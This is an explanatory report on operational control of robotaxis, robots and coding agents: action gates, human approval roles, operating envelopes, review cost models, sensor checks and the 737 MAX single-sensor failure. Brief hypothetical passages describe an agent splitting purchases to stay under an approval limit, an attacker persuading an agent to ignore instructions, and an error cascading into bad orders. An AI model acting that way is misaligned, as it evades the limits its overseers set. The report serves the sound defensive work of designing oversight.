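# Operational control of physical and agentic AI: checking inputs, limiting actions and placing human decisions

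## What operational control means for robots, vehicles and software agents

Operational control means keeping a running autonomous system within its permitted actions, and correcting or stopping it when it goes outside them. Such systems, for example a driverless taxi or a program that edits code and runs commands on a company's servers, act for minutes or hours without a person directing each step. Operational control begins after design and training, when the live system is about to act and a person or another piece of software must decide whether it may.

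Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the material world, through vehicles, robots, drones or plant equipment. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) also requires the system to keep some representation of what its actions will cause, intervene through a physical interface, and use the results to adjust. This definition includes a traffic system that retimes its signals from detector data, even though it has no body, but excludes a learned simulator on its own, because it doesn't act on the physical world. Physical AI differs from ordinary automation in degree, and the paper acknowledges that the field hasn't agreed on a definition.

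A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), databases or other services. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, says that tools are what make the model an agent, because without them it can only return text. The software around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness, supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. The harness matters for control because it can check what the model proposes before the computer carries it out.

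Both kinds of system run the same loop. They sense or read input, estimate the situation, choose an action, put it through a check, act, and observe the result, which they use in the next cycle.

### A robotaxi at a junction

Suppose a Waymo robotaxi has to turn left at a junction where roadworks have narrowed the street. Waymo has published enough detail for us to follow the turn step by step, though all of it is the company's own description.

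The Waymo car senses its surroundings with three instruments that fail in different ways. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026), lidar (ranging by laser) measures the geometry of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. The onboard computer matches the sensor data against a stored map to locate the car, and identifies the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. Waymo says the computer then predicts the many paths each of them might take.

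Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that share estimation. A fast one fuses the sensor streams, and a slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower model can contribute a signal to turn around even if the lane is physically clear. The system uses the output of both components to generate trajectories, which are paths for the next stretch of road.

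A separate onboard layer in Waymo's system then tests each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Engineers call this kind of component a run-time monitor. Waymo describes the layer as independent, but according to its 2025 post, the main model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". That suggests the layer shares some information with the model it checks, and how much they share would matter a good deal to an auditor.

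The car steers and brakes, the other traffic reacts, the sensors pick up the reaction, and the cycle starts again.

If the cones are ambiguous, the vehicle can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a very similar case, in which the worker looks at live camera feeds and a 3D rendering of what the car has detected, rewinds if necessary, and confirms which lane the cones close. In harder cases the worker can propose a path. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the worker gives advice and the car stays in control throughout. The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, and uses the answer as one more input. It may still stop if that looks safest, and sometimes a roadside crew has to retrieve it.

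### A coding agent deleting a file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and one configuration file looks obsolete. Before changing anything, the agent searches the project for the file's name, opens the files that might use it, and checks the recent change history in git, the version-control system. From this, it estimates that nothing depends on the file.

That estimate can be wrong because another program has changed a file since the agent read it (Claude Code's harness adds a note to the model's context when this happens). The agent can also lose the developer's instructions, such as "Leave the config folder alone". When a long session fills the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, the harness condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. The company advises users to put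 lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at every session.

The model now proposes a shell command that deletes the file. The proposal is only text, and nothing has happened yet. An action gate, a check between the agent and its tools, allows the command, blocks it or escalates it to a person. In Claude Code's manual mode, the gate is a prompt that the developer must answer. In auto mode, a classifier checks the call and tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode for most paid plans in August 2026.

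If the gate allows the command, the shell deletes the file and the output returns to the model. The agent then runs the project's tests to see whether anything broke. If something did, the next question is whether the agent can restore the file.

Whether the developer can recover the file's contents depends on which tool removed them. Claude Code takes a snapshot before its file-editing tools change anything, so the developer could rewind if the agent had used one of those. But Anthropic's documentation says that rewinding does not cover changes made by shell commands. In that case, git still holds a copy if somebody had committed the file. Without a commit or another backup, the contents may be lost. Two actions with nearly the same effect on the project can therefore differ in whether anyone can undo them, and a gate that checks only an action's apparent purpose will miss this.

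### Where a person can stand

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch and be ready to intervene, or review it afterwards. The first two roles are usually called "in the loop" and "on the loop", but people use these labels loosely enough to cause trouble. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal distinction. When a person must approve, the process produces no output without their contribution. When a person watches, the process runs by default, and they can prevent, change or override what it does.

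A practical test is whether the action waits when the person is away. The person is a gate if it waits and a switch if it goes ahead, regardless of their formal role. A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become, while a ten-second window for a veto is a switch, even though older scales of automation list the two as neighbouring steps.

Review afterwards corrects the system's later behaviour but does not change the individual action. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers after the students have read them. Baum and Laux distinguish review from watching by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, not by how much time has passed. Someone who checks a day's decisions in one batch before the organisation releases them can still step in before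 they take effect.

They add a further kind of influence, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. In their example, the driver of a car confirms each lane change (a gate) and can override the route (a switch). Emergency braking is over before anyone could react, so people can influence it only through the thresholds that trigger it. One person can hold all of these roles in the same vehicle.

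Each position has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Supervision from further back, through objectives and aggregate results, scales well but finds harm to individuals late. The book calls approval of each action by an agent on a long task "impossible by construction", which seems too strong, since Claude Code's manual mode does prompt before file edits and shell commands. The real problem is probably whether anyone still reads the prompts by the hundredth one.

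Real arrangements don't always fit the scheme. Waymo's *Advice, not control* states that the company's remote workers don't continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to requests that the car initiates, so they aren't watchers. They aren't quite gates either, because the car may resolve the situation before they answer. But when a car has stopped and can't continue without an answer, the worker is in effect a gate for that one manoeuvre. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that one could treat the car during those moments as having dropped to a lower level of automation, in which a human shares responsibility for the driving. The roles are also hard to separate with coding agents, because the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is about this double role.

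### Milliseconds, seconds, hours

The available position depends heavily on time. The Shanghai team describes nested loops that run on different timescales: milliseconds for motor commands, seconds for the policies that string movements together, and minutes or hours for task allocation. A still slower loop feeds deployment data back into training.

The layers can't replace one another because they work at different speeds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 14 centimetres in a 10-millisecond control step. Koopman puts a remote-assistance request at "a few tens of seconds", and at that speed the car would travel more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. It may well be crawling or stationary while it waits for an answer, so it wouldn't necessarily cover that distance. But a remote person who can help it get past traffic cones would still be too slow to help if a child ran into the road. Protecting the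 child requires a fast on-board system, and Waymo reports that even its vision-language models are too slow for real-time control.

Paul Golding of the chip maker Analog Devices told EE World that, as a rule of thumb, the shorter the time for a decision and the larger its consequences, the more deterministic the technology has to be. A robot hand catching a slipping vial of blood needs a reflex, but a plan for crossing the factory can come from a slower, probabilistic model because its mistakes are recoverable. Golding's company sells components for the fast reactions, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it matches how Waymo describes the split between fast and slow components in its own system. The rule applies poorly to coding agents, because a slow planner's mistake may be a deletion that nobody can reverse.

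Audits take place on a scale of hours and days. Baum and Laux mention daily logs and weekly reviews. Waymo runs an automated "Critic" over its driving logs to flag poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives, retrains the driving model and tests it in simulation before release.

A software agent does not have to keep a motor running, so its control loop can usually wait. Holding a delete command for a minute delays the developer by a minute. A person can therefore approve nearly every step a coding agent takes, which is not possible with a car's brakes. The pressure against doing so is economic, because these agents are meant to run unattended. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. The reviewer can still decide whether the code goes into the product, but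 it is too late to block the commands the agent ran overnight.

### Where the subject comes from

Most of these ideas predate AI. Nimmo (2007), in *What is a supervisory system?*, dates the start of computer control in process plants to the early 1970s, when the computer could do little more than change the setpoints (target values, for a temperature or a flow) of separate electronic controllers. Those controllers made the fast corrections, and engineers called the arrangement supervisory control. Autopilots divide the work similarly. The pilot selects a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces.

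Robotics took up the idea for work in places people couldn't go. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators, focusing on how people supervise semiautonomous systems. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan built a system in which the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performs the well-defined subtasks under supervision, a division of labour that still seems current. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) looked back over 1940 to 1985 and described the field moving from designing displays and controls, to modelling the whole control loop including the operator, to building computers that aid the operator's decisions and carry them out.

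Researchers in human-computer interaction have designed semi-autonomous software agents for programming and web use for decades, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes. More recent agents use a language model to choose their actions. *Claude Code*, a technical primer, likens today's coding agents to ReAct, a 2022 framework by Yao and colleagues that interleaves a model's written reasoning with calls to tools. Products that let such models act on real systems have spread since about 2023. That same year, RT-2 combined vision-language pretraining with robot demonstrations, so robots and software agents now share some underlying technology.

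Vehicles, software agents and industrial systems differ in how much they do without a human decision. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles with no human driver, and Anthropic has made automatic checking the default for many of its coding users. In industrial plants, where supervisory control developed, *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) reports that most AI agents still only monitor equipment and flag anomalies, leaving decisions to an operator. Krans and Idzikowski work for an engineering firm that builds such systems, so they have little reason to understate progress. TechTarget similarly concludes that agents in industry coordinate work more than they control machines.

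### Momentum, undoing and copying

The shared loop makes it tempting to carry safeguards straight across from vehicles to software, or back. Three differences get in the way.

Cutting the power to a car at speed, or to a robot holding a load overhead, creates a new hazard, so stopping safely requires a planned manoeuvre and dedicated hardware. Waymo's cars carry backup steering and braking, and a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. A coding agent is easier to stop. Pressing a key cancels the running tool call, and the model waits. However, anything the agent has already launched on another machine may keep running.

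Physical actions are generally harder to undo than software actions. The Shanghai team says physical systems lack an exact and inexpensive reset. An engineer can restart a simulation from a saved state, but nobody can do that with a spilled chemical. Some software actions can be undone, but others can't. Anthropic grades harm in its agents' sessions from 0 to 10. Level 0 is a fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, level 7 includes deleting rows from a live database, and level 10 includes leaking a company's entire source code. A backup doesn't help with the leak because somebody else now has a copy. Snapshots don't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

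The sharpest difference between vehicles and software agents is how easily they can be copied. Adding a robotaxi requires another car, while adding an agent requires only a command. A coding agent can also start subagents, which work in their own contexts and return only a summary to the agent that launched them. Rewinding the main session usually doesn't restore the files the subagents edited. A developer who could follow one agent's steps is soon reading summaries from several, and the number of actions that need checking grows much faster than the number of people available to check them. Vehicles share part of this problem, because when a fleet runs the same driving software, a fault in it is present in every car at once.

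## Decide which decisions the machine may take alone

People can't check everything, so somebody has to decide in advance which actions they should check. Requiring approval for every action doesn't solve this problem. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes a factory where an AI system runs overnight and leaves a long queue of recommendations that a person must approve before they take effect.

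The alternative is to go through the system's actions one kind at a time, rate each kind, and decide who may take it.

### List, rate, assign

The list of actions should include everything the system can do, even things nobody intends it to do. For a coding agent, the list starts with its tools and whatever its credentials let it access. For a car, it covers the manoeuvres, including stopping, because stopping in the wrong place can be the most dangerous option.

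Each action then gets ratings for consequence, reversibility, uncertainty and time to harm. Consequence is how bad the result would be if the action were wrong. Reversibility is whether anyone could undo it, and how difficult or expensive that would be. Uncertainty is how likely the system is to have misjudged the situation, and how well anyone knows that likelihood. Manufacturing Today recommends sorting decisions by these first three. Time to harm is how soon the damage would happen, which matters because a person can't prevent damage that happens before they can respond.

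Each action is assigned to the machine, a person or nobody. The machine takes its assigned actions alone, while a person decides on or approves theirs. The system can't take an action assigned to nobody, no matter who approves it. The assignments below are illustrative, not any company's policy.

| Action | Consequence if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Uncertainty | Time to harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
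| Car brakes for a child | Death or injury | No | Usually low | About a second | Machine |
| Stopped car picks a lane through confusing cones | Collision, or a blocked street | Partly | High | Minutes, while it waits | Machine, with a person's advice |
| Car enters a flooded underpass | Danger to passengers | No | High | Seconds | Nobody |
| Agent reads a project file | Small | Nothing to undo | Low | None by itself | Machine |
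| Agent deletes a file that has no backup | Lost work | No | Medium | Immediate | Person |
| Agent publishes the company's source code | Severe | No | Medium | Immediate | Nobody |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the business automation company Dayos sorted its own IT tickets before letting an agent handle them. Dayos scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, such as password resets and status inquiries, with a biweekly audit of a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between two systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes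 to permissions. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. The case study is evidence that this sorting is workable, but it gives no error rates from which to judge its safety.

Dayos lets the agent handle access requests alone and counts them as fully reversible. That placement looks doubtful, because revoking access doesn't retrieve what someone copied in the meantime. The line between an access request and a permission change, which the agent may never make, is also unclear. The agent itself classifies each ticket, so an error could move a ticket out of the group that Dayos reserves for people.

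OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests a coarser method, where developers rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high. The rating depends on whether the tool can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Developers can set the agent to pause for an automatic check before it uses a high-risk tool, or to send the action to a person. Rating tools this way is quick, but a shell is a single tool that can list a folder or erase it, so a coding agent also needs ratings for kinds of command.

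The right rating can also change from hour to hour. Manufacturing Today gives the example of stopping a machine, which may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process. The list entry "Stop the machine" is therefore too broad unless it includes the conditions.

### Write the operating envelope

A system's operating envelope consists of its approved actions and the conditions under which they are approved. For road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain, which comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. An operational design domain specifies the area, road types, speed range, weather, light and time of day.

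An entry in the envelope is of little use unless it states a limit, how to measure the condition, and what the car should do when it crosses the limit. "No heavy rain" could be replaced with "If the wipers run at full speed for two minutes, finish the current block and pull over," which adds all three, although wiper speed is a crude measure of rain.

A software agent's envelope consists mostly of permissions. The coding agent's envelope might let it read the whole project, write only to its own branch (a separate line of changes in git), contact three named websites, use a test-database password that expires tonight, and spend up to $20 on rented computing. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose case IMDA also includes, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, caps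 expense claims, and limits the total bank transfer to base salary plus a margin. The company says secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it.

IMDA advises organisations to enforce such limits through access controls rather than instructions in the agent's prompt. An agent can lose an instruction when its harness condenses a long session, or an attacker can persuade it to ignore one, but it can't use a password it doesn't have. IMDA also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley apply the same standard more strictly to industrial agents. They argue that no path through the code should allow a medicine dose above protocol or let a building controller disable fire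 safety. They write for an industry group that promotes digital twins (live software models of equipment) as the place to enforce such limits, but the principle doesn't depend on digital twins.

Permissions work less well for vehicles. An operator can withhold a password from an agent, but a car can leave its operating envelope without doing anything if conditions change around it, such as when fog sets in.

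### What a single level of automation hides

Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for undersea vehicles that summarises in one number how work is divided between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first, then informs the person always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

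SAE's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need that person inside its domain, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading a company's own agents, cites these levels as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

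A single number for the level of automation doesn't record who does what. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. When the robotaxi asks a remote worker which lane the cones close, the car gathers the information, the worker helps to analyse it, and the car chooses its path and drives. At OCBC, a Singapore bank in IMDA's collection, an agent reads customers' financial documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth, but people make the decision. An auditor couldn't tell from a single level that a person helps with analysis for the robotaxi and makes the choice at the bank.

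Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes human work rather than just replacing it. They therefore judge a design first by its effect on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. A bank clerk who only reads finished memos may lose the ability to notice what a memo leaves out.

Scales for software agents have the same weakness, and their labels are inconsistent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead. A "consultant" on the Morris scale is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while on the Feng scale it is a person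 whom a largely self-directed agent consults. Sources also describe the approver differently. *Defining AI Agents* describes someone the agent needs only when it is stuck, whereas TrustX describes someone who gives approval in specified risky situations. The difference matters because an agent that is about to delete the wrong database may not be stuck. OpenAI's guide treats the two as separate reasons to involve a person, and recommends handing over both after repeated failures and before high-risk actions.

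The Feng scale correctly treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be made to ask before every step, and an agent that has only a calculator can safely run all day unsupervised. IMDA likewise separates how freely an agent decides from what it can access or change.

Levels are still useful for deciding how much review a project needs before launch. The drug maker MSD, also in IMDA's collection, grades its agents on five levels for this purpose, with reviews ranging from a light check to a full architecture review. But deciding who may approve a deletion requires the list of actions.

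### When asking a person pays

For an action that the machine might take alone, the choice between acting and asking comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful and *L* the loss if it is. If the machine simply acts, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, the organisation pays *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. It also still suffers the harm that the reviewer fails to catch, which is *p* × *L* × *m*, where *m* is the reviewer's miss rate. Asking is cheaper when *c* + *p* × *L* × *m* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to:

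*p* × *L* × (1 − *m*) > *c*

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, each harmful action loses $50,000, and asking a person to review an action costs $10. Without review, the expected loss is $50 per action. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves $45 of that, for a net gain of $35. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as someone clicking through routine prompts might, saves $6.80, so each review loses $3.20. The break-even catch rate is 20%. Below that, the company would do better to drop the review and spend the money on another safeguard.

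We can use the same quantities to identify actions that the system shouldn't take at all. With the poor reviewer, each reviewed action costs $53.20 on average ($43.20 in missed harm plus the $10), and letting the machine act alone costs $50. If the action is worth only $30 to the company, both options cost more than it is worth, so the system shouldn't take it. With the good reviewer, the cost falls to $15 and the action becomes worth taking.

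The rule must also account for reviewers rejecting harmless actions. If they do so 2% of the time at a cost of $100, that adds about $2 to the cost of every question. The miss rate also tends to rise with the number of questions, which is a reason to filter before asking. If an automatic check can pick out a group of actions in which one in a hundred is harmful, even the 13.6% reviewer saves $68 per question. Golding's design for monitoring data centres, as he described it to EE World, filters in a similar way. Each circuit board runs statistics that need little compute, and a reasoning model that needs much more receives only the anomalies the board can't resolve.

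Often nobody knows *p*. If it could be anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred, the good reviewer saves between $4.50 and $450 per question, and the rule doesn't settle whether to ask. Asking seems wise in that case, at least until there is a record from which to estimate *p*. The rule also treats one loss of $50 million as equal to a thousand losses of $50,000. A company that would go bankrupt from the single large loss should not accept this. A hard limit is better than an average for deaths and ruinous losses.

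A reviewer's answer helps only if it arrives before the harm. If the reviewer answers in time on only 60% of occasions, the $45 saving falls to $27, and for a car about to hit something it is zero. A coding agent can usually hold the action until the answer comes, so the cost of waiting is included in *c*. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when the supervisor is unreachable. That suits a file deletion, but a moving car has no neutral option, because braking and carrying on both carry risks.

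Organisations often start by requiring human approval for everything and relax this later. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Manufacturing Today that most customers at first let agents only recommend network policies, and may later drop the approval requirement for one defined class of decision while keeping it for others. Widening authority one class at a time is sound, but it is easy to underestimate how much evidence it requires. In the example above, the 90% reviewer is no longer worth the cost when *p* falls below about one in 4,500. To be 95% confident that *p* is that low, a company would need roughly 13,500 similar actions in a row without a harmful one, under unchanged conditions, and a few weeks of operation may provide far fewer.

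### Where the assignment goes wrong

The most obvious failure is an action missing from the list. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can do almost anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, so no list will be complete. IMDA's remedy is to deny any action that no policy covers. An entry can also cover more than its author intended. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by Tencent, lets developers pre-approve a command pattern, such as one for fetching a page of documentation. A later command can start the same way but also write an unexpected file. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval when such a command looks suspicious, but this helps only if its check detects the command.

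Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. An agent that needs approval for any purchase over $500 can make forty purchases of $499 and spend nearly $20,000 without asking anyone. Terminal 3's ceiling on the whole transfer prevents this because it limits the total, not just each payment. Harmful combinations of different actions are harder to catch than excessive totals. Stanford University lists read-only actions, such as searching, as a sign of a low-risk system, which is reasonable for an agent that can only read. But an agent that can also send web requests could read a confidential file and then leak it. IMDA suggests mapping the paths that untrusted data can take through a system, and the same map would show where confidential data could get out.

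An error in one step can also affect later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure and orders far too much stock in later steps because of it. Each order may be correct given that figure. Even when the steps are unrelated, the risk grows with their number. If each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, a run of a thousand steps has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful step.

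The hardest failure to guard against is a system leaving its operating envelope without detecting it. A map boundary is easy to check, but a car may not detect ice until its wheels slip. A director at Critical Manufacturing, which sells production software, says that sensor values alone don't show which product is on a factory line or how the equipment is configured. A temperature that is right for one product could therefore spoil the next, with no change in the reading.

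Manufacturing Today proposes that a system lose authority automatically when its confidence drops or it meets conditions outside its validated experience. This depends on the confidence dropping when it should, and a model can be highly confident and still wrong about a situation unlike any in its training. In software, restricting access often avoids the problem. An agent whose password opens only the test database doesn't have to recognise which database it has reached, as it would if it had only been told to use that one. A car has no equivalent protection against ice or fog, so it has to detect them, and a camera with a dirty lens may not show the fog.

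## Check the sensor data and other inputs before acting on them

A car can stay within its operating envelope only if its measurements are right, and a run-time monitor that uses the same wrong measurements won't catch the error.

### Combining several sensors into one estimate

A car's computer has to combine the separate streams of data from its sensors into a single estimate of where the car is, what surrounds it and how everything is moving. Engineers call this sensor fusion.

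The computer first aligns the readings in time. Cameras, lidar and radar measure at different moments, so each reading needs a time stamp. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the computer combines a new lidar scan with a camera image a tenth of a second older, a parked van could appear in two places about 1.4 metres apart. To avoid this, the computer uses the car's speed to project the older reading forward.

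It then weights each reading by its precision. Suppose lidar puts the van 40 metres ahead with a typical error of 0.1 metres, while the camera puts it at 42 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, which gives lidar a weight of 100 and the camera a weight of 1:

(100 × 40 + 1 × 42) / 101 ≈ 40.02 metres

The typical error of the combined estimate is 1/√101, or just under 0.1 metres. The planner can use that figure as a measure of confidence, for example by leaving a wider gap when the error grows. But the calculation assumes the errors are independent and the stated precision is right. If the lidar has slipped on its mount and reads three metres too far, the formula still gives it 100 times the camera's weight and yields an error of about 0.1 metres. That figure covers only the noise the engineers allowed for, so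 faults need separate checks.

Some systems switch between estimates instead of averaging them. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Three conventional programs separately estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line. One used GPS, one detected the line in camera images, and one added up accelerations from inertial sensors. The system used GPS by default, switched to the camera program if GPS was missing or less accurate, and used the inertial program only when it had neither. It could also slow the aircraft, which shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve.

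### Range, age and agreement

The easiest check compares a reading with what is physically possible. A wheel-speed sensor that reads 900 km/h on a city street is broken, and one that jumps from 50 to 90 km/h in a hundredth of a second probably is too. Golding, the Analog Devices engineer, gave EE World an example of data that should fail this check. Engineers often rotate photographs slightly to get extra training images, but doing the same to motion-sensor data from a human body eventually produces readings for a person standing upside down.

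A range check misses values that are wrong but possible. For example, a sensor stuck at a typical value can pass for hours. However, a perfectly constant reading from a moving car is suspicious because real sensors produce some noise.

Old data can look normal too. A frozen camera feed of a clear road still shows a clear road after a pedestrian has stepped out. The computer should compare each time stamp with its own clock and discard readings older than a set limit. Engineers can calculate the limit from the position error the car can tolerate. If that error is half a metre at 50 km/h, an uncorrected reading expires after 36 milliseconds. The check fails if a device puts a new time stamp on an old image, so an auditor should find out which component writes the stamp.

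Sensors that measure the same thing should roughly agree. If two readings differ by more than their normal errors can explain, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. With three sensors, the computer can take the middle value, which one bad reading can't move far. With only two, if they disagree, it usually has to stop relying on both and switch to something simpler.

### When two sensors fail together

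Suppose a machine has two sensors, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the machine needs a reading). If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same demand once in a million demands.

That figure is usually too optimistic because a power surge or a design flaw can disable both sensors, and a technician can make the same calibration error on both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote several definitions, including one from the nuclear industry that requires the faults to result directly from a shared cause and to exist at the same time or within a short interval.

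The usual way to include such failures, which exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* explains, is to assume that a fraction β (beta) of each sensor's failures comes from a shared cause. If *p* is the chance that one sensor fails on a given demand, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The independent part is 0.00095², or about 0.9 in a million. The sensors therefore fail together about 51 times in a million demands, which is about 51 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

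Adding a third sensor of the same kind lowers the rate only from 51 to 50 in a million if the shared causes disable all three. Halving each sensor's failure rate lowers it to about 25, and cutting β from 5% to 1% lowers it to about 11. Spending money on a different type of sensor, a separate power supply or a second technician may therefore achieve more than buying another copy. The 5% is only an illustration, and a real β is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

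Shared causes of error are easy to overlook. In the Collins demonstration, both the steering network and one of the programs checking it relied on camera images, so glare could cause errors in both. The GPS program was a better check because it did not rely on those images.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too steep.

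Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reported that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, a function that Boeing had not disclosed to the pilots (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). The crew of the previous flight had similar problems after that sensor was installed. Their defect entry was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the aircraft flew again.

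AVweb's *Lion Air* attributes the bad readings to a calibration error that maintenance staff missed. A miscalibrated sensor still responds to real changes and can give believable values, so a range check may well miss the error. Comparing the sensor with the aircraft's second angle-of-attack sensor would have been a better check. MCAS only added a correction to an aircraft that pilots were already flying, so it could have shut off when the sensors disagreed. A driverless car cannot as easily switch off its main estimate of the road if that estimate becomes unreliable.

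MCAS relied on a single sensor, so the pilots had to recognise and counter a false activation. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, citing The Seattle Times, puts the actual response time at about eight seconds. It also describes a simulator test in which two activations with no pilot correction made the control column too heavy to move.

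Five months after the Lion Air crash, a similar malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX and killed 157 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both accidents in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The board's chairman said in a statement that the crews had faced several alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" of the Ethiopian aircraft. If several instruments use the same bad input, it can trigger several alarms, and the crew then has to find a single fault behind warnings that seem to point to different ones.

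Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the crash. Pilot training and maintenance played a part along with the sensor.

### Situations unlike the training data

Even when all the sensors work and agree, the learned model that interprets their data can receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Collins deliberately trained its steering network on morning images only, then ran it at four in the afternoon. The conventional monitors had to intervene to keep the aircraft safe. Another program checked whether the camera input resembled the training data, and the system used the result to decide whether normal taxiing could resume.

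*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two small neural networks to measure how unfamiliar an input is. The first has random settings that stay fixed. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, using only data from successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar input and differ more on unfamiliar input, so the gap between them serves as a score.

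However, a robot may cope well with an unfamiliar object, so Römer and colleagues added a second signal that measures how uncertain the robot's controller is about its next movements. They generate many candidate plans for the same moment and calculate their entropy, which measures how scattered the plans are. Simple variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two very different plans that are both sound.

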